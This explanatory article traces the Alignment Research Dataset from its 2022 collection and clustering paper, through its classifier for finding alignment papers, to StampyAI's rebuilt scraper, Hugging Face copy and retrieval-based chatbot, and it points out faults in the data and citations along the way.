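# The Alignment Research Dataset, from its 2022 paper to its maintenance by StampyAI

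## How the corpus was collected in 2022

The Alignment Research Dataset is a corpus of research papers, forum posts, blogs, books, wiki pages and transcripts of talks on AI alignment, in a form that a computer can search or learn from. Jan Kirchner, Logan Smith, Jacques Thibodeau, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds released version 1.0 in June 2022. They used it to map the field in an accompanying paper, *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). Volunteers at StampyAI, the group behind AISafety.info, have since taken over the scraper, the code that fetches documents from websites and converts them to plain text.

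### A literature spread over forums and blogs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the aim of alignment research as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. Much of this research never appears in a journal. Researchers post it on personal blogs, on the Alignment Forum (a moderated site for technical discussion), or on LessWrong, the larger community forum where every Alignment Forum post also appears.

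Kirchner and colleagues say that people in the field use several media at once because ideas spread faster that way, but that this makes the literature hard for newcomers to navigate. The same team surveyed alignment researchers in 2022 and published the answers that December in *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment*. About half the respondents shared their research mainly on the Alignment Forum. Only 22 people answered, and the team had advertised the survey there, so the true share may well be lower. One respondent gave reasons other than speed for posting on the forum, saying that writing for an audience makes assumptions explicit and that someone else may develop the idea.

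Kirchner and colleagues found existing bibliographies of the field incomplete, out of date and hard for a program to read. The first two complaints apply to the one they built on, Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, from December 2020. It catalogued research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. Riedel and Deibel aimed for full coverage only of formally published work and preprints from 2016 to 2020 by organisations with a safety focus, which came to about 360 items. The database also held about 570 items from categories it covered only partially, including older papers and blog posts. Riedel and Deibel called their selection of blog posts haphazard. It included 106 posts from the Alignment Forum, compared with 2,138 in version 1.0 of the corpus.

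The third complaint is less fair to them. Anyone could download their list as a spreadsheet or as a library for Zotero, a reference manager, and a program can read both. But these files contained only titles, authors, dates and citation counts. The texts were still scattered across dozens of websites in half a dozen formats, and nobody had put them in one file.

### Embeddings

The map in the 2022 paper and the search in later versions of the corpus both depend on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model produces to represent a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even when they have no words in common.

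Suppose a model represents every text with just two numbers. The question "Will a robot let people turn it off?" becomes (0.8, 0.6), a paper called "Keeping agents open to shutdown" becomes (0.6, 0.8), and a paper on export rules for computer chips becomes (−0.6, 0.8). The score for two texts is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. For the question and the shutdown paper, that is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. For the question and the chip paper, it is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Each pair of numbers, drawn as an arrow on a graph, has length 1, so scores can range from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match. A search program computes the score for every stored text and returns the highest. Here it returns the shutdown paper, which a search for the question's own words would have missed.

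Kirchner and colleagues used SPECTER, the Allen Institute for AI's model for scientific papers, to turn each article's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers.

### A project at AI Safety Camp

The corpus began with a team at the sixth AI Safety Camp that set out to build tools for alignment researchers from language models, the kind of AI that generates text. The camp is a programme in which small teams, many of them new to the field, work on a research problem together. The team, mentored by McDonell and Reynolds, planned a program that condenses existing research into summaries, one that expands a rough outline into a draft forum post, and one that supplies counterarguments on request. To adapt a general language model to these tasks, the team needed a large body of alignment writing to train it on.

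Smith worked on these tools with a six-month, $40,000 stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement. Others joined through the "accelerating-alignment" chat channel on the server of EleutherAI, an open research collective. Daniel Clothiaux helped write the code and extract the articles.

From the start, the team worried that a tool that helps people do alignment research faster could also help people who are trying to make AI more powerful. The survey write-up describes the team's compromise, which was to keep most of the tools private and make the corpus public. In the post that announced the release, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the team hoped the corpus would be used for a search service that works by meaning, writing assistants, and copies that would preserve the research through a global catastrophe.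 It already had a prototype of the search service. A commenter responded at once to the idea of preserving the research, offering to pay for a version that people could read offline on their phones.

The paper has two titles. The preprint server arXiv lists it as "Researching Alignment Research: Unsupervised Analysis". The PDF is titled "Understanding AI alignment research: A Systematic Analysis", which is also the title the team asked people to cite.

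### Collection, source by source

The original code is on GitHub under the account "moirage". It has a separate script for nearly every kind of source, because each kind had to be handled differently.

Forum posts were the simplest to collect. The team fetched them through GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong and its sister forums. Version 1.0 included posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. After the release, a team member extended the collection script to the Effective Altruism Forum and posted the result as a separate file, with the score, votes and comments for each post.

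Papers on arXiv took more judgement, since arXiv has no category for alignment. The team started from Riedel and Deibel's list and added papers by hand, some from other bibliographies and some on its own judgement, with strict selection to keep out irrelevant papers. Because it started from their list, the team inherited much of Riedel and Deibel's test for inclusion, which excluded a paper if its authors would probably have written it without any concern about transformative AI. A paper on fooling image classifiers, for example, could fail that test even if it was useful to safety researchers.

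Kirchner and colleagues called the hand-picked papers level-0. They then collected other arXiv papers that the level-0 papers cite, and called those level-1. They took the text from the LaTeX files, the typesetting source that most authors upload with the PDF, and converted it with pandoc, a document format converter. This keeps equations as readable text, whereas extracting them from a PDF often garbles them.

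Most of the starting lists dated from 2020 or earlier and nobody had updated them, so the level-0 set had fewer papers from later years, when the field was growing. The team filled the gap with 4,621 more papers from cs.AI, arXiv's section for artificial intelligence, which a classifier had picked out as likely alignment research. It also kept a public spreadsheet of its arXiv papers and took suggestions. When a reader of the announcement proposed the ML Safety Newsletter as a source, a team member added most of the papers from its past issues.

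For papers and reports that existed only as PDFs, the team used grobid, a program that extracts the title, authors, sections and references from a scholarly PDF as structured text. It converted ebooks with pandoc. Recordings of talks and interviews took the most work. The team transcribed them with otter.ai, a commercial service, and paid people to correct the output, since speech recognition makes mistakes with technical terms and names. Five people worked on the transcripts. The work was unfinished at the release, and the team was asking for volunteers.

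The remaining scripts cover blogs, the wiki Arbital, the summaries in the Alignment Newsletter, and Distill, an online journal of machine learning. From some of these sources the team took everything, whatever the subject. The repository has saved copies of about fifty Distill articles, including "Why Momentum Really Works" and "How to Use t-SNE Effectively", which are tutorials on general techniques with no particular bearing on alignment. To avoid duplicates, the team stopped halfway through scraping the blog of Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, when it noticed that the posts were already on the Alignment Forum. A team member later said that this account was from memory and that the overlap had been checked on a handful of posts.

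Another script handles a spreadsheet of questions and answers from Stampy, the group that would take over the corpus in 2023.

### The record format

The team published version 1.0 as a single file in the JSON Lines format, in which each line is one document. A line consists of named fields, or keys, each with a value. The README of the repository, *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022), has a full example for an arXiv paper. Its keys fall into a few groups:

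- The title, authors, abstract, web address, and dates of publication and last change.
- How the team made the text: the original file type (LaTeX) and the program that converted it (pandoc).
- The text itself in Markdown, a light markup for headings and emphasis, with the paper's bibliography alongside.
- Three keys about relevance, which are "citation_level", "alignment_text" and "confidence_score".

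The keys about relevance matter most to anyone who wants only the alignment research. The citation level is 0 for a hand-picked paper, 1 for a paper that one of those cites, and so on. The second key is "pos" if a person labelled the paper as alignment research and "unlabeled" if nobody did. No value marks a paper that somebody read and rejected, so "unlabeled" covers both overlooked alignment papers and unrelated works such as statistics textbooks. The confidence score is the classifier's estimate of the paper's relevance.

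Other sources have different keys. For example, a transcript has no journal reference, and a forum post has no LaTeX file. Sources that record the same thing use the same name for it, but the README doesn't list which keys each source has. The team advised users to read the script for the source they were using and to write code that carries on when a key is missing. This is tolerable for feeding all the text to a language model, as the team planned to do, but awkward for someone who wants, say, every document from 2019 with its author, since they have to check whether each source includes dates and authors.

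### What version 1.0 contained

The rows of the source table in *Researching Alignment Research* add up to about 41,600 documents. Five rows account for nine tenths of them.

| Source | Documents | Place in the 2022 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong posts | 28,252 | Left out of the map of the field |
| arXiv cs.AI papers from the classifier | 4,621 | Added as a result of the analysis |
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 | Alignment research |
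| arXiv level-1 papers | 1,679 | Baseline |
| arXiv level-0 papers | 707 | Alignment research |
| All other sources | about 4,200 | Varies |

The corpus contains 89,240,129 tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model splits text into. The paper gives two figures for LessWrong, 28,252 in the table and 28,259 in the running text.

About two thirds of the documents come from LessWrong, whose members write about rationality, philosophy, self-improvement and many other topics besides AI. A large part of the dataset is therefore not alignment research, and Kirchner and colleagues did not treat it as such. They based their map on the Alignment Forum and arXiv, which they called the two largest "non-redundant" sources. That description suggests some double counting in the corpus, since Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong. StampyAI's volunteers later warned people who train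 language models on the corpus that its LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk.

The level-1 papers served as a baseline. A standard work on neural networks cited by an alignment paper, for example, is about AI but not alignment, so it is a good contrast for a program learning to identify alignment research. The Alignment Forum posts and level-0 papers, which the team first mapped as alignment research, total 2,845 documents, about 7 percent of the corpus.

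The team ran its analysis on a snapshot of the corpus from 21 March 2022 but released a snapshot from 4 June, after adding new material. Counts from a repeat of the analysis on version 1.0 therefore probably won't exactly match the paper's.

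## What the 2022 paper found in the corpus

In 2022 there was no agreed way to divide alignment research into subfields. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) therefore had an algorithm group texts by similarity, then looked at what each group was about. They used Alignment Forum posts and level-0 arXiv papers, which have a more consistent format than the blogs, books and transcripts in the rest of the corpus.

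### How the team made the map

The team embedded each text with SPECTER, which turned it into 768 numbers that work like coordinates in a 768-dimensional space. For forum posts, the team used the first two to five paragraphs in place of an abstract.

The team used an algorithm called k-means to find groups among these positions. The user chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm places that many centres among the texts. It assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The team also tried other algorithms, but found k-means easy to interpret and consistent from one run to the next.

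K-means produces as many clusters as the user asks for, so the team used the "elbow method" to choose the number. It plotted the total distance between the texts and their cluster centres for different numbers of clusters. This total always falls as clusters are added, reaching zero when every text has its own, so the team looked for the bend in the curve where extra clusters stop making much difference, and settled on five.

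The team made the picture with UMAP, an algorithm that arranges the texts on a flat page so that similar texts tend to be close together. They set it to use each text's 250 nearest neighbours. Other settings gave much the same picture, but it became unstable below 40 neighbours.

The paper shows the clusters as colours on the two-dimensional plot. A reader of the announcement, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, worried that the team had clustered the points using only the plot's two dimensions and so lost most of the information. One of the authors replied that the team had run k-means on all 768 dimensions. The clusters overlap slightly in the plot, which would be impossible if k-means had used only the two dimensions shown.

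### The five clusters

| Label | Articles | Subject | Authors with the most articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | AI that acts in an environment, typically trained by trial and error | Levine (55), Abbeel (34), Dragan (29), Russell (23), Armstrong (22) |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Formal concepts for thinking about alignment | Armstrong (154), Garrabrant (95), Demski (94), Wentworth (57), "Diffractor" (44) |
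| Tool alignment | 593 | AI that turns an input into an output, such as a language model | Steinhardt (20), Hendrycks (17), Hubinger (14), Christiano (13), Kohli (11) |
| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | Kokotajlo (21), Dafoe (19), Worley (11), Clark (10), Armstrong (9) |
| Value alignment | 670 | Working out what people want and stopping AI from acting against it | Armstrong (54), Byrnes (32), Christiano (29), Ngo (25), Shah (25) |

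SPECTER's input did not include authors' names, yet the top five authors are mostly different in each cluster, which is some evidence that the clusters reflect real differences in research. The exception is Stuart Armstrong, who is in the top five in four of the five clusters.

The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, but the forum posts and level-0 papers in the paper's own source table total only 2,845. Kirchner and colleagues don't explain the difference of 356. The dates don't obviously account for it, since the June snapshot they released would normally have more documents than the March one they analysed.

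### Growth, and the split between forum and arXiv

Kirchner and colleagues found that the number of articles published each year grew from under 20 in 2017 to over 400 by 2022. Some of this growth may come from people moving to a new venue, since the Alignment Forum opened in 2018.

Most researchers had written fewer than five articles, but six had written more than 60. Forum posts usually had one author and nearly always fewer than five, while a few arXiv papers had more than 60 authors. The team thought the difference might reflect the forum's emphasis on speed, but also noted that not all forum users could add co-authors to a post until 2019.

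The clusters also differ in where their articles appear. Work on foundations, values and governance is mostly on the Alignment Forum, while work on agents and tools is mostly on arXiv.

Foundations work is also the most concentrated among a few researchers. The team measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is the average difference in output between two researchers, divided by twice the average output. It is 0 if everyone writes the same number of articles and close to 1 if one person in a large field writes everything. For example, if three people write one article each and a fourth writes nine, the coefficient is 0.5. Foundations had the highest coefficient of the five clusters. As the table above shows, its top five authors have 444 author credits among the cluster's 988 articles, while the top five in tool alignment have 75 among 593.

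In the announcement, the team concluded that foundations research was insular and poorly connected to applied work. The concentration of authors supports the claim of insularity, but the claim of poor connection rests largely on a gap between foundations and agent alignment in the UMAP plot. The team later filled part of that gap by adding more arXiv papers, so some of the apparent isolation came from papers the corpus had missed.

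### Is the map unbiased?

The paper calls the analysis "unbiased", while the announcement calls it "(comparatively) unbiased", which is fairer. Individual researchers had written overviews from their own view of the field, whereas the algorithm produced this map without being given the subfields. But people still made several of the decisions that shaped the map.

Kirchner and colleagues chose the number of clusters by looking for the bend in a curve. They acknowledge that this choice has "a subjective component", since two people can see the bend at different places. With four or six clusters, the list of subfields would have been different.

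The team also chose the labels, after looking at the leading authors in each cluster and skimming the articles. As a check, it made word clouds of each cluster's most frequent words and judged that they agreed well with the labels. This is a weak check, because the people who chose the labels also judged the agreement. The team had also removed words that were very common in all five clusters, including "agent", so use of that word doesn't distinguish the agent alignment cluster from the others.

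The most serious problem is that the texts differ in format. An arXiv abstract is a formal summary, while a forum post may open with an anecdote or a reply to someone else's post. The team lists this difference among the remaining biases. A commenter observed that one dimension of the picture closely tracks style, from academic to blog-like. If SPECTER's embeddings reflect style as well as subject, k-means may have partly grouped the texts by where they appeared. The finding that theory is on the forum and applied work is on arXiv would then be partly circular. Clustering each source separately would have helped settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

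The team gives several other caveats:

- Some important topics may be missing because researchers keep dangerous ideas private.
- Counting articles favours questions that are easy to write about. A short forum post counts as much as a paper that took a year.
- Texts in the same cluster need not have the same method or research agenda.
- The field was growing so fast that any description of it could soon be out of date.

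The team hoped that funders would compare its map with other overviews to find neglected areas. This is risky, since a cluster may be small only because its work takes longer to publish.

Leaving out blogs, reports and newsletters could also have distorted the map. Kirchner and colleagues thought this was unlikely to cause a strong bias, because authors often announce or repost such work on the Alignment Forum.

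### The classifier

Kirchner and colleagues had started from outdated bibliographies, which made the yearly number of arXiv papers appear to fall sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept rising. To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier to recognise alignment research.

The team used logistic regression, one of the simplest methods. It multiplies each of a paper's 768 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights so that level-0 papers score high and level-1 papers, which the level-0 papers cite, score low. The team trained it on 80 percent of these papers and kept the other 20 percent, about 480 papers, for testing.

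On the test papers, the classifier had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75. This means that if someone picks one level-0 paper and one level-1 paper at random, the classifier gives the level-0 paper the higher score three times out of four. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would have an AUC of 1. The team called this good performance, but someone still needs to check the filter's output because it puts one pair in four in the wrong order.

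The test was hard in some ways. Level-1 papers are close to alignment research by construction, and some may be alignment papers that the team had overlooked, in which case the classifier's correct answers were counted as errors. The level-0 list also relied on Riedel and Deibel's criterion, which considers why a paper was written, and an abstract often doesn't reveal this. In two further, easier tests, the classifier rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics and accepted Alignment Forum posts, but neither result is much evidence that it can tell alignment research from other AI research.

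The team then scored every paper in arXiv's cs.AI section and added those that scored above 75 percent to the corpus. They chose this cutoff by looking at the scores of Alignment Forum posts and skimming papers. The AUC is also 0.75 by coincidence.

The AUC doesn't tell us how many of the 4,621 added papers really were alignment research. That depends on the cutoff and on how common alignment papers are in cs.AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cutoff lets through 40 percent of alignment papers and 5 percent of all others, and that the classifier scores 10,000 papers:

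- If 3,000 of them are about alignment, it picks 1,200 of those and 350 others, so 77 percent of its picks are correct.
- If only 300 are about alignment, it picks 120 of those and 485 others, so 20 percent are correct.

The classifier is equally good in both cases. About 30 percent of the papers in the team's training and test data were level-0, but cs.AI covers all kinds of AI research, so alignment papers probably made up a much smaller share of it. The team could have estimated what share of the classifier's picks were correct by reading a random sample of a few hundred of them, but the paper doesn't give this figure.

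With the new papers included, the arXiv curve rose as fast as the forum's, and the team concluded that the earlier fall had been spurious. Papers were surely missing, but the additions outnumber the level-0 papers by more than six to one, so the new curve mostly reflects the classifier's selections. If the classifier wrongly accepts a steady share of papers, the number it selects will rise whenever cs.AI grows, even if alignment research doesn't.

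The team also checked its five clusters by running UMAP again on the enlarged collection, and found that the original clusters still occupied separate regions. It did not rerun k-means, so it is unknown whether the enlarged collection would divide into the same five groups. When a reader raised this, one of the authors agreed that the clusters might look slightly different.

### What happened to the classifier's picks

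In 2023, after StampyAI took over the corpus, its volunteers published a dataset card (a description of the data) for the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. They wrote that they could not verify that the papers scoring over 75 percent were about alignment, so they included the text only of papers that a person had labelled as alignment research. They kept the entries for the papers that version 1.0 had marked "unlabeled" but removed their text.

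In a later change, *add loader script*, Daniel O'Connell supplied a program that downloads the data and skips any entry without text. The program also leaves out the key that separates labelled from unlabelled papers, although the card still explained that key. Anyone who used it would therefore get only papers that a person had approved, with no sign that a classifier had suggested others. By October 2024, the card for the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* no longer mentioned the classifier and described the arXiv portion as "relevant research papers".

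This was a sensible choice for a collection that would supply answers to a chatbot, where an irrelevant paper does more harm than a missing one. It also means that the published data no longer relies on the 2022 paper's method for keeping the corpus current, which was to filter new arXiv papers automatically.

### Prototypes and promised updates

Kirchner and colleagues also described three early tools built on the corpus. The simplest was an interactive version of the map, in which a user could select a dot to see the article's title.

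To build another tool, which summarised articles, the team further trained GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on the corpus. The team then wrote a prompt that made the model produce a short summary of a given article. The paper doesn't report how accurate the summaries were.

The third was a search engine. A user entered the address of an Alignment Forum post, and the program extracted the text, embedded it with SPECTER, and looked for similar articles using Pinecone, a commercial vector database that returns the stored embeddings closest to a query. An "Explain" button sent the abstracts of the original post and a search result to one of OpenAI's language models, which wrote a comparison. Because the search started from a post, it suited researchers who wanted related work better than newcomers with a question.

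The team planned to monitor the field and "publish regular updates to our analysis", but no later edition of the map seems to have appeared. arXiv shows only the original submission of *Researching Alignment Research*, from 6 June 2022. The team's next publication, *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment*, came out that December without new clusters or growth figures. The team still expected to build and learn from prototypes, and promised a follow-up post about using AI to speed up alignment research. Outsiders would have had trouble updating the map because the team offered its analysis code only on request. In 2026, a commenter on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, which presents a database of papers, suggested making a similar map by clustering the papers' embeddings and having a language model summarise each cluster.

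Other developers took up the search engine sooner. In September 2022 a Stampy volunteer reported in *AI Alignment Literature* (2022) that several software engineers who had worked together on Stampy were moving to alignment full-time, as a group called Alignment Ecosystem Development. The volunteer had a new project with them to make the corpus searchable for alignment researchers, and a few prototypes were already running on Google's cloud service.

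## How StampyAI rebuilt the corpus for a chatbot in 2023

In March 2023, a LessWrong user called ArthurB offered $5,000 for the best chatbot built by the end of the month that could respond to newcomers' common mistakes about alignment. The Stampy volunteers were already making the corpus searchable, and they and several outsiders then connected it to a language model that could write answers.

### The bounty

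ArthurB announced the offer in *Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo* (2023). The bingo card stands for the mistaken opinions that people tend to go through when they first hear about the risks of AI. ArthurB thought a long list of questions and answers would help, but that a chatbot could do better. The plan was to index LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, Arbital, and good papers and books, then have ChatGPT search the index and write an answer that reflected the documents. ArthurB saw no need to train a model on them. A chatbot that searched the index might give an irrelevant answer, but would seldom contradict the views common on LessWrong.

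One commenter preferred carefully edited answers to "even a somewhat good chatbot". Others pointed out that Stampy already had a collection of these on AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site about existential risk from AI. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos on the subject, started the site. By its soft launch, it had 280 finished answers and hundreds of drafts, and small teams of paid editors had spent two three-month fellowships improving them.

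Stampy's volunteers entered an early prototype that summarised these answers and selected documents from the corpus. Thomas Broadley entered a chatbot that used only the articles on AISafety.info. He adapted it from an example for LangChain, a software library that connects language models to documents. Another entrant put a demo on the chat service Discord, and three students at McGill University entered AlignmentSearch, which used the corpus.

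ArthurB gave the prize to the user laserfiche and called the winning entry the only submission, although at least four other people had posted entries in the same thread. Broadley and the McGill students planned to contact Stampy about working together, and laserfiche offered to help the other teams. On 13 April the Stampy volunteers presented five of the demos side by side in a slide deck, *AI Safety + Alignment* (2023), and listed combining them as one of the next steps.

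### How AlignmentSearch answered a question

The McGill students first split the documents into chunks of about 220 tokens, or roughly 160 words, plus some padding. At that size, the 89 million tokens of version 1.0 would make about 400,000 chunks. The students added the author and title to each chunk, then embedded the result with OpenAI's model text-embedding-ada-002.

One of their example questions was "What is Paul Christiano's view on Interpretability Research". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. AlignmentSearch handles the question in four steps:

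1. It embeds the question with the same OpenAI model.
2. It finds the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A paragraph by Christiano about interpretability can be a close match even if it doesn't mention him, because his name is attached to the chunk.
3. It puts these chunks into a prompt for ChatGPT, with the question and instructions on how to cite sources.
4. ChatGPT writes an answer with numbered links to the original documents.

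The attached name makes a match more likely, but these steps don't restrict the search to Christiano's own writing. A post by someone else disputing his views could also match closely, and ChatGPT would then have to distinguish his views from the other author's.

The chunks filled most of the prompt, so for follow-up questions the students had room only for the user's last four questions and ChatGPT's latest answer. Users could also skip ChatGPT and see the search results directly.

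In this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds relevant text and a language model uses it to write an answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced it because the knowledge a model picks up in training is hard to update or trace to a source. Lewis and Perez's models set records on three question-answering tests and wrote more factual text than a leading model without retrieval. But those models were trained to use the retrieved text, while the students only prompted ChatGPT, so these results aren't evidence of how well AlignmentSearch worked.

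Embedding the whole corpus, 1.2 gigabytes of data, cost about $50. OpenAI's previous model was roughly 500 times more expensive and would have cost about $25,000. The students offered their embeddings to anyone building a similar tool.

The students removed LessWrong posts with negative karma, which readers had voted down, so that the chatbot wouldn't repeat foolish claims. This filter misses bad posts that few people voted on. The students kept posts on subjects other than AI because these were sometimes useful. For example, a user could describe a cognitive bias and find out its name.

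The corpus ended in June 2022, so it had nothing about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. The students were working on an update and wanted the corpus to refresh automatically every day or week.

The students thought AlignmentSearch's answers were far better than those of ChatGPT alone, and at least as good as those of GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on stronger models. They published no test questions or scores to support this impression. One user found that it had trouble with basic questions. Asked why people think AI is an existential risk, it gave a short reason, cited the same source for the opposite view, and strayed into the need for technical research. The students agreed that such errors were a problem, but said they saw fewer with the full corpus, which the public site wasn't using yet.

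In the bounty thread, a commenter argued that GPT-4 with the largest available context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) would beat any custom chatbot. Another said that pasting most of "List of Lethalities", Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, into GPT-4's instructions had almost worked. But GPT-4's window held about 8,000 tokens, and the corpus was about 2,800 times larger than even the 32,000-token version then on the way. Someone would have had to choose in advance which documents to include, whereas a search could select them for each question.

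The students answered a similar objection, that their site was just a worse Bing, by calling it a specialised Bing with a slightly weaker model. They said it was very good at finding relevant paragraphs about alignment. They had also tried their system with GPT-4 and found the results remarkable, but were impressed by how well the cheaper ChatGPT did with a good prompt. Neither side published a comparison on the same questions. The objection counts against using a cheap model more than against searching the corpus, since a search can supply passages to GPT-4 too.

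### The rebuilt scraper

StampyAI's volunteers also needed a corpus that stayed current, and they wanted to prioritize quality over quantity. They started from the 2022 code. Its file list, *alignment research dataset*, includes a file of shared code alongside the separate scripts, a structure the volunteers could extend.

The scraper's README, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, explains how the new scraper works. Each source has its own version of a class (a reusable piece of code) called AlignmentDataset. On each run, the class for a blog lists the posts on the site, skips those whose addresses StampyAI already has, and downloads and converts the rest one at a time. It pauses between posts if the site limits how fast a program can make requests. The scraper includes ready-made classes for common types of website, so a volunteer can often add a blog with a few lines of code.

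If an article has the required fields, the scraper saves it in MySQL, a widely used database program. Version 1.0 was one large file, but in a database the volunteers can add or correct a single article without changing the rest. Another command splits new and changed articles into chunks, embeds the chunks and uploads them to an index in Pinecone, the vector database that the 2022 team used for its search prototype. According to the README, each embedding has 1,536 numbers, and embeddings are compared using the same kind of score as in the two-number example of the robot and the off switch.

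Some documents, such as a PDF report or a single web page, don't belong to any site worth scraping in full. The volunteers list these in Google spreadsheets. They enter whatever they know in a messy input sheet, and a script fills in the title, authors and other details on a clean sheet, which the scraper reads. Anyone can suggest a document through a form.

For forum posts, the volunteers set requirements for tags, the subject labels that users attach to posts. A clean-up script finds posts that don't meet the requirements, marks them as invalid and schedules them for removal from Pinecone. The selection therefore depends on how well users tag posts, but this method takes much less work than having someone read each one.

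The code is public, but running all of it requires a MySQL database and accounts or keys for Google Cloud, OpenAI, Pinecone and Coda, the document service where StampyAI keeps its answers. The volunteers hadn't yet documented how they scrape one table of sources, and left a note in the README to do so.

### The Hugging Face copy

StampyAI published the rebuilt corpus on Hugging Face, where anyone could download it without running the scraper. Its card, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, gives a total of 14,271 documents, about a third as many as version 1.0. Most of the reduction must come from LessWrong, which now supplied only "selected posts". StampyAI had made the opposite choice to the McGill students, who found the unrelated posts useful.

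In August 2024, LessWrong posts made up about 13 percent of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* by file size, although they had been two thirds of the documents in version 1.0. ArXiv papers took up 117 megabytes, Alignment Forum posts 80, individually chosen documents 70, and LessWrong posts and blogs 56 each. The card's count of 14,271 documents may be out of date, because the volunteers last edited the card about three months before they uploaded most of these files.

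All entries now have the same seven basic keys: an identifier, source, title, authors, text, web address and date of publication. Users can therefore list all documents from 2019 and their authors, for example, much more easily than in version 1.0.

The sources changed too. The old and new sets can be compared using a list in the program O'Connell wrote to load an earlier state of the Hugging Face copy.

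- **Added:** the reading list of the course AGI Safety Fundamentals, OpenAI's research pages, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a second DeepMind blog, EleutherAI's blog, Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, and the ML Safety Newsletter. StampyAI also added YouTube transcripts, including those of Rob Miles's channel, Evan Hubinger's talks and the AI Safety Reading Group.
- **No longer listed:** the blogs Wait But Why, Qualia Computing and AI Pulse, and the separate categories for ebooks, reports, Google documents, papers from outside arXiv, and audio transcripts.

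Some documents from the old categories may still be in the file of individually chosen documents. The repository's *Commit History*, a log of changes, has entries for removing the ebooks and adding "special docs", but no reasons for either. It is therefore unclear what happened to the transcripts that the 2022 team paid people to correct.

One of the copy's faults is the emphasis on doom in its LessWrong posts. The card warns about this but doesn't give the size of the imbalance or describe a fair balance. Although the warning covers only training, a chatbot that searches the corpus can have the same problem. If pessimists wrote most of the passages about a question, most of the text the language model receives before answering will be pessimistic.

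The forum posts also lack their comments. In a note in the code, O'Connell explains that replies can be nested to any depth, which doesn't fit Hugging Face's table format. The copy includes the number of comments on each post but not their text. The omission matters because objections in this literature often appear in the comments. In ArthurB's thread, for example, the comments contain the entries, the argument about GPT-4 and the name of the winner.

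The licence is another weak point. O'Connell's program left the licence field blank, and the card lists the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. StampyAI can apply this licence to its own code, but other people wrote most of the text, and nothing on the card shows that they gave permission. Someone who wants to republish a blog post from the corpus therefore can't rely on the MIT label alone. A commenter on ArthurB's post had pointed out that LessWrong's terms of use prohibited scrapers, and the thread included a suggestion to ask the owners of the texts.

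The citation that StampyAI asks people to use has an impossible arXiv number. arXiv numbers begin with two digits for the year and two for the month, and this one has 22 as the month. The mistake came from the 2022 team, whose README for version 1.0, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, has the same number. The team gave the correct number in its announcement, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, and StampyAI's card links to the right paper just above the faulty citation.

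O'Connell's program made the citation worse by giving all five authors wrong first names. Jan Kirchner became Joshua, for example, and Logan Smith became Lauren. The initials are all correct, so someone probably guessed the names from the README's citation, which has only initials. Anyone who copies these details makes the paper harder to find and may prevent citation indexes from crediting it.

### The chatbot of December 2023

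On 22 December 2023 StampyAI launched a prototype chatbot on the rebuilt corpus. In AISafety.info's announcement, *AI Safety Chatbot*, the team says the chatbot builds on AlignmentSearch. It answers questions in the same four steps, retrieving the chunks from Pinecone and using OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, a cheaper model than GPT-4, to write the answer. A commenter in the bounty thread had described a plan to use a model fine-tuned on the alignment literature, but at launch fine-tuning was still an idea for later.

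The chatbot differed most from AlignmentSearch in its corpus. A scraper would periodically fetch new articles from trusted sources, and a separate process would add documents that users suggested. The team concluded that the chatbot would always have newer information to draw on, but this is true only if someone keeps the scraper running.

In their April slides, the volunteers had aimed to avoid jargon and match the language to the user. The prototype offered three levels of complexity, which differed only in the instructions to the model. All three used the same chunks, so a beginner's answer might still come from a passage written for specialists. The team also wrote a glossary of one-sentence definitions, which users could see by holding the pointer over a term in an answer. One such term was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people aim for it.

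A language model always wrote the first answer, even when AISafety.info already had a human-written one. Below it, the chatbot suggested follow-up questions that the site's editors had answered, and showed their answers on a darker background to distinguish them from generated text. This order is odd for a project with hundreds of edited answers, and the team later reversed it. According to AISafety.info's later explanation, *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot gives the human-written answer when there is one and generates one only when there isn't.

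To reduce invented claims, the team linked each answer to its source documents, experimented with the prompt's wording, and tried to keep poor articles out of the corpus. Readers can check an answer by following its links, but the model can still misrepresent a source or cite it for a claim it doesn't support, and readers who don't check won't notice. The team warned that the prototype might give wrong answers despite its references.

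StampyAI published no accuracy test with the launch. AISafety.info listed buttons for rating answers and better methods for evaluating prompts among its future plans. Users could report a bad answer by copying it into a form, *Stampy Chatbot Issues*. The team also logged every conversation, but had no process for finding complaints in the logs. User reports can show what sorts of errors occur, but not how often, because users don't report errors they don't recognise.

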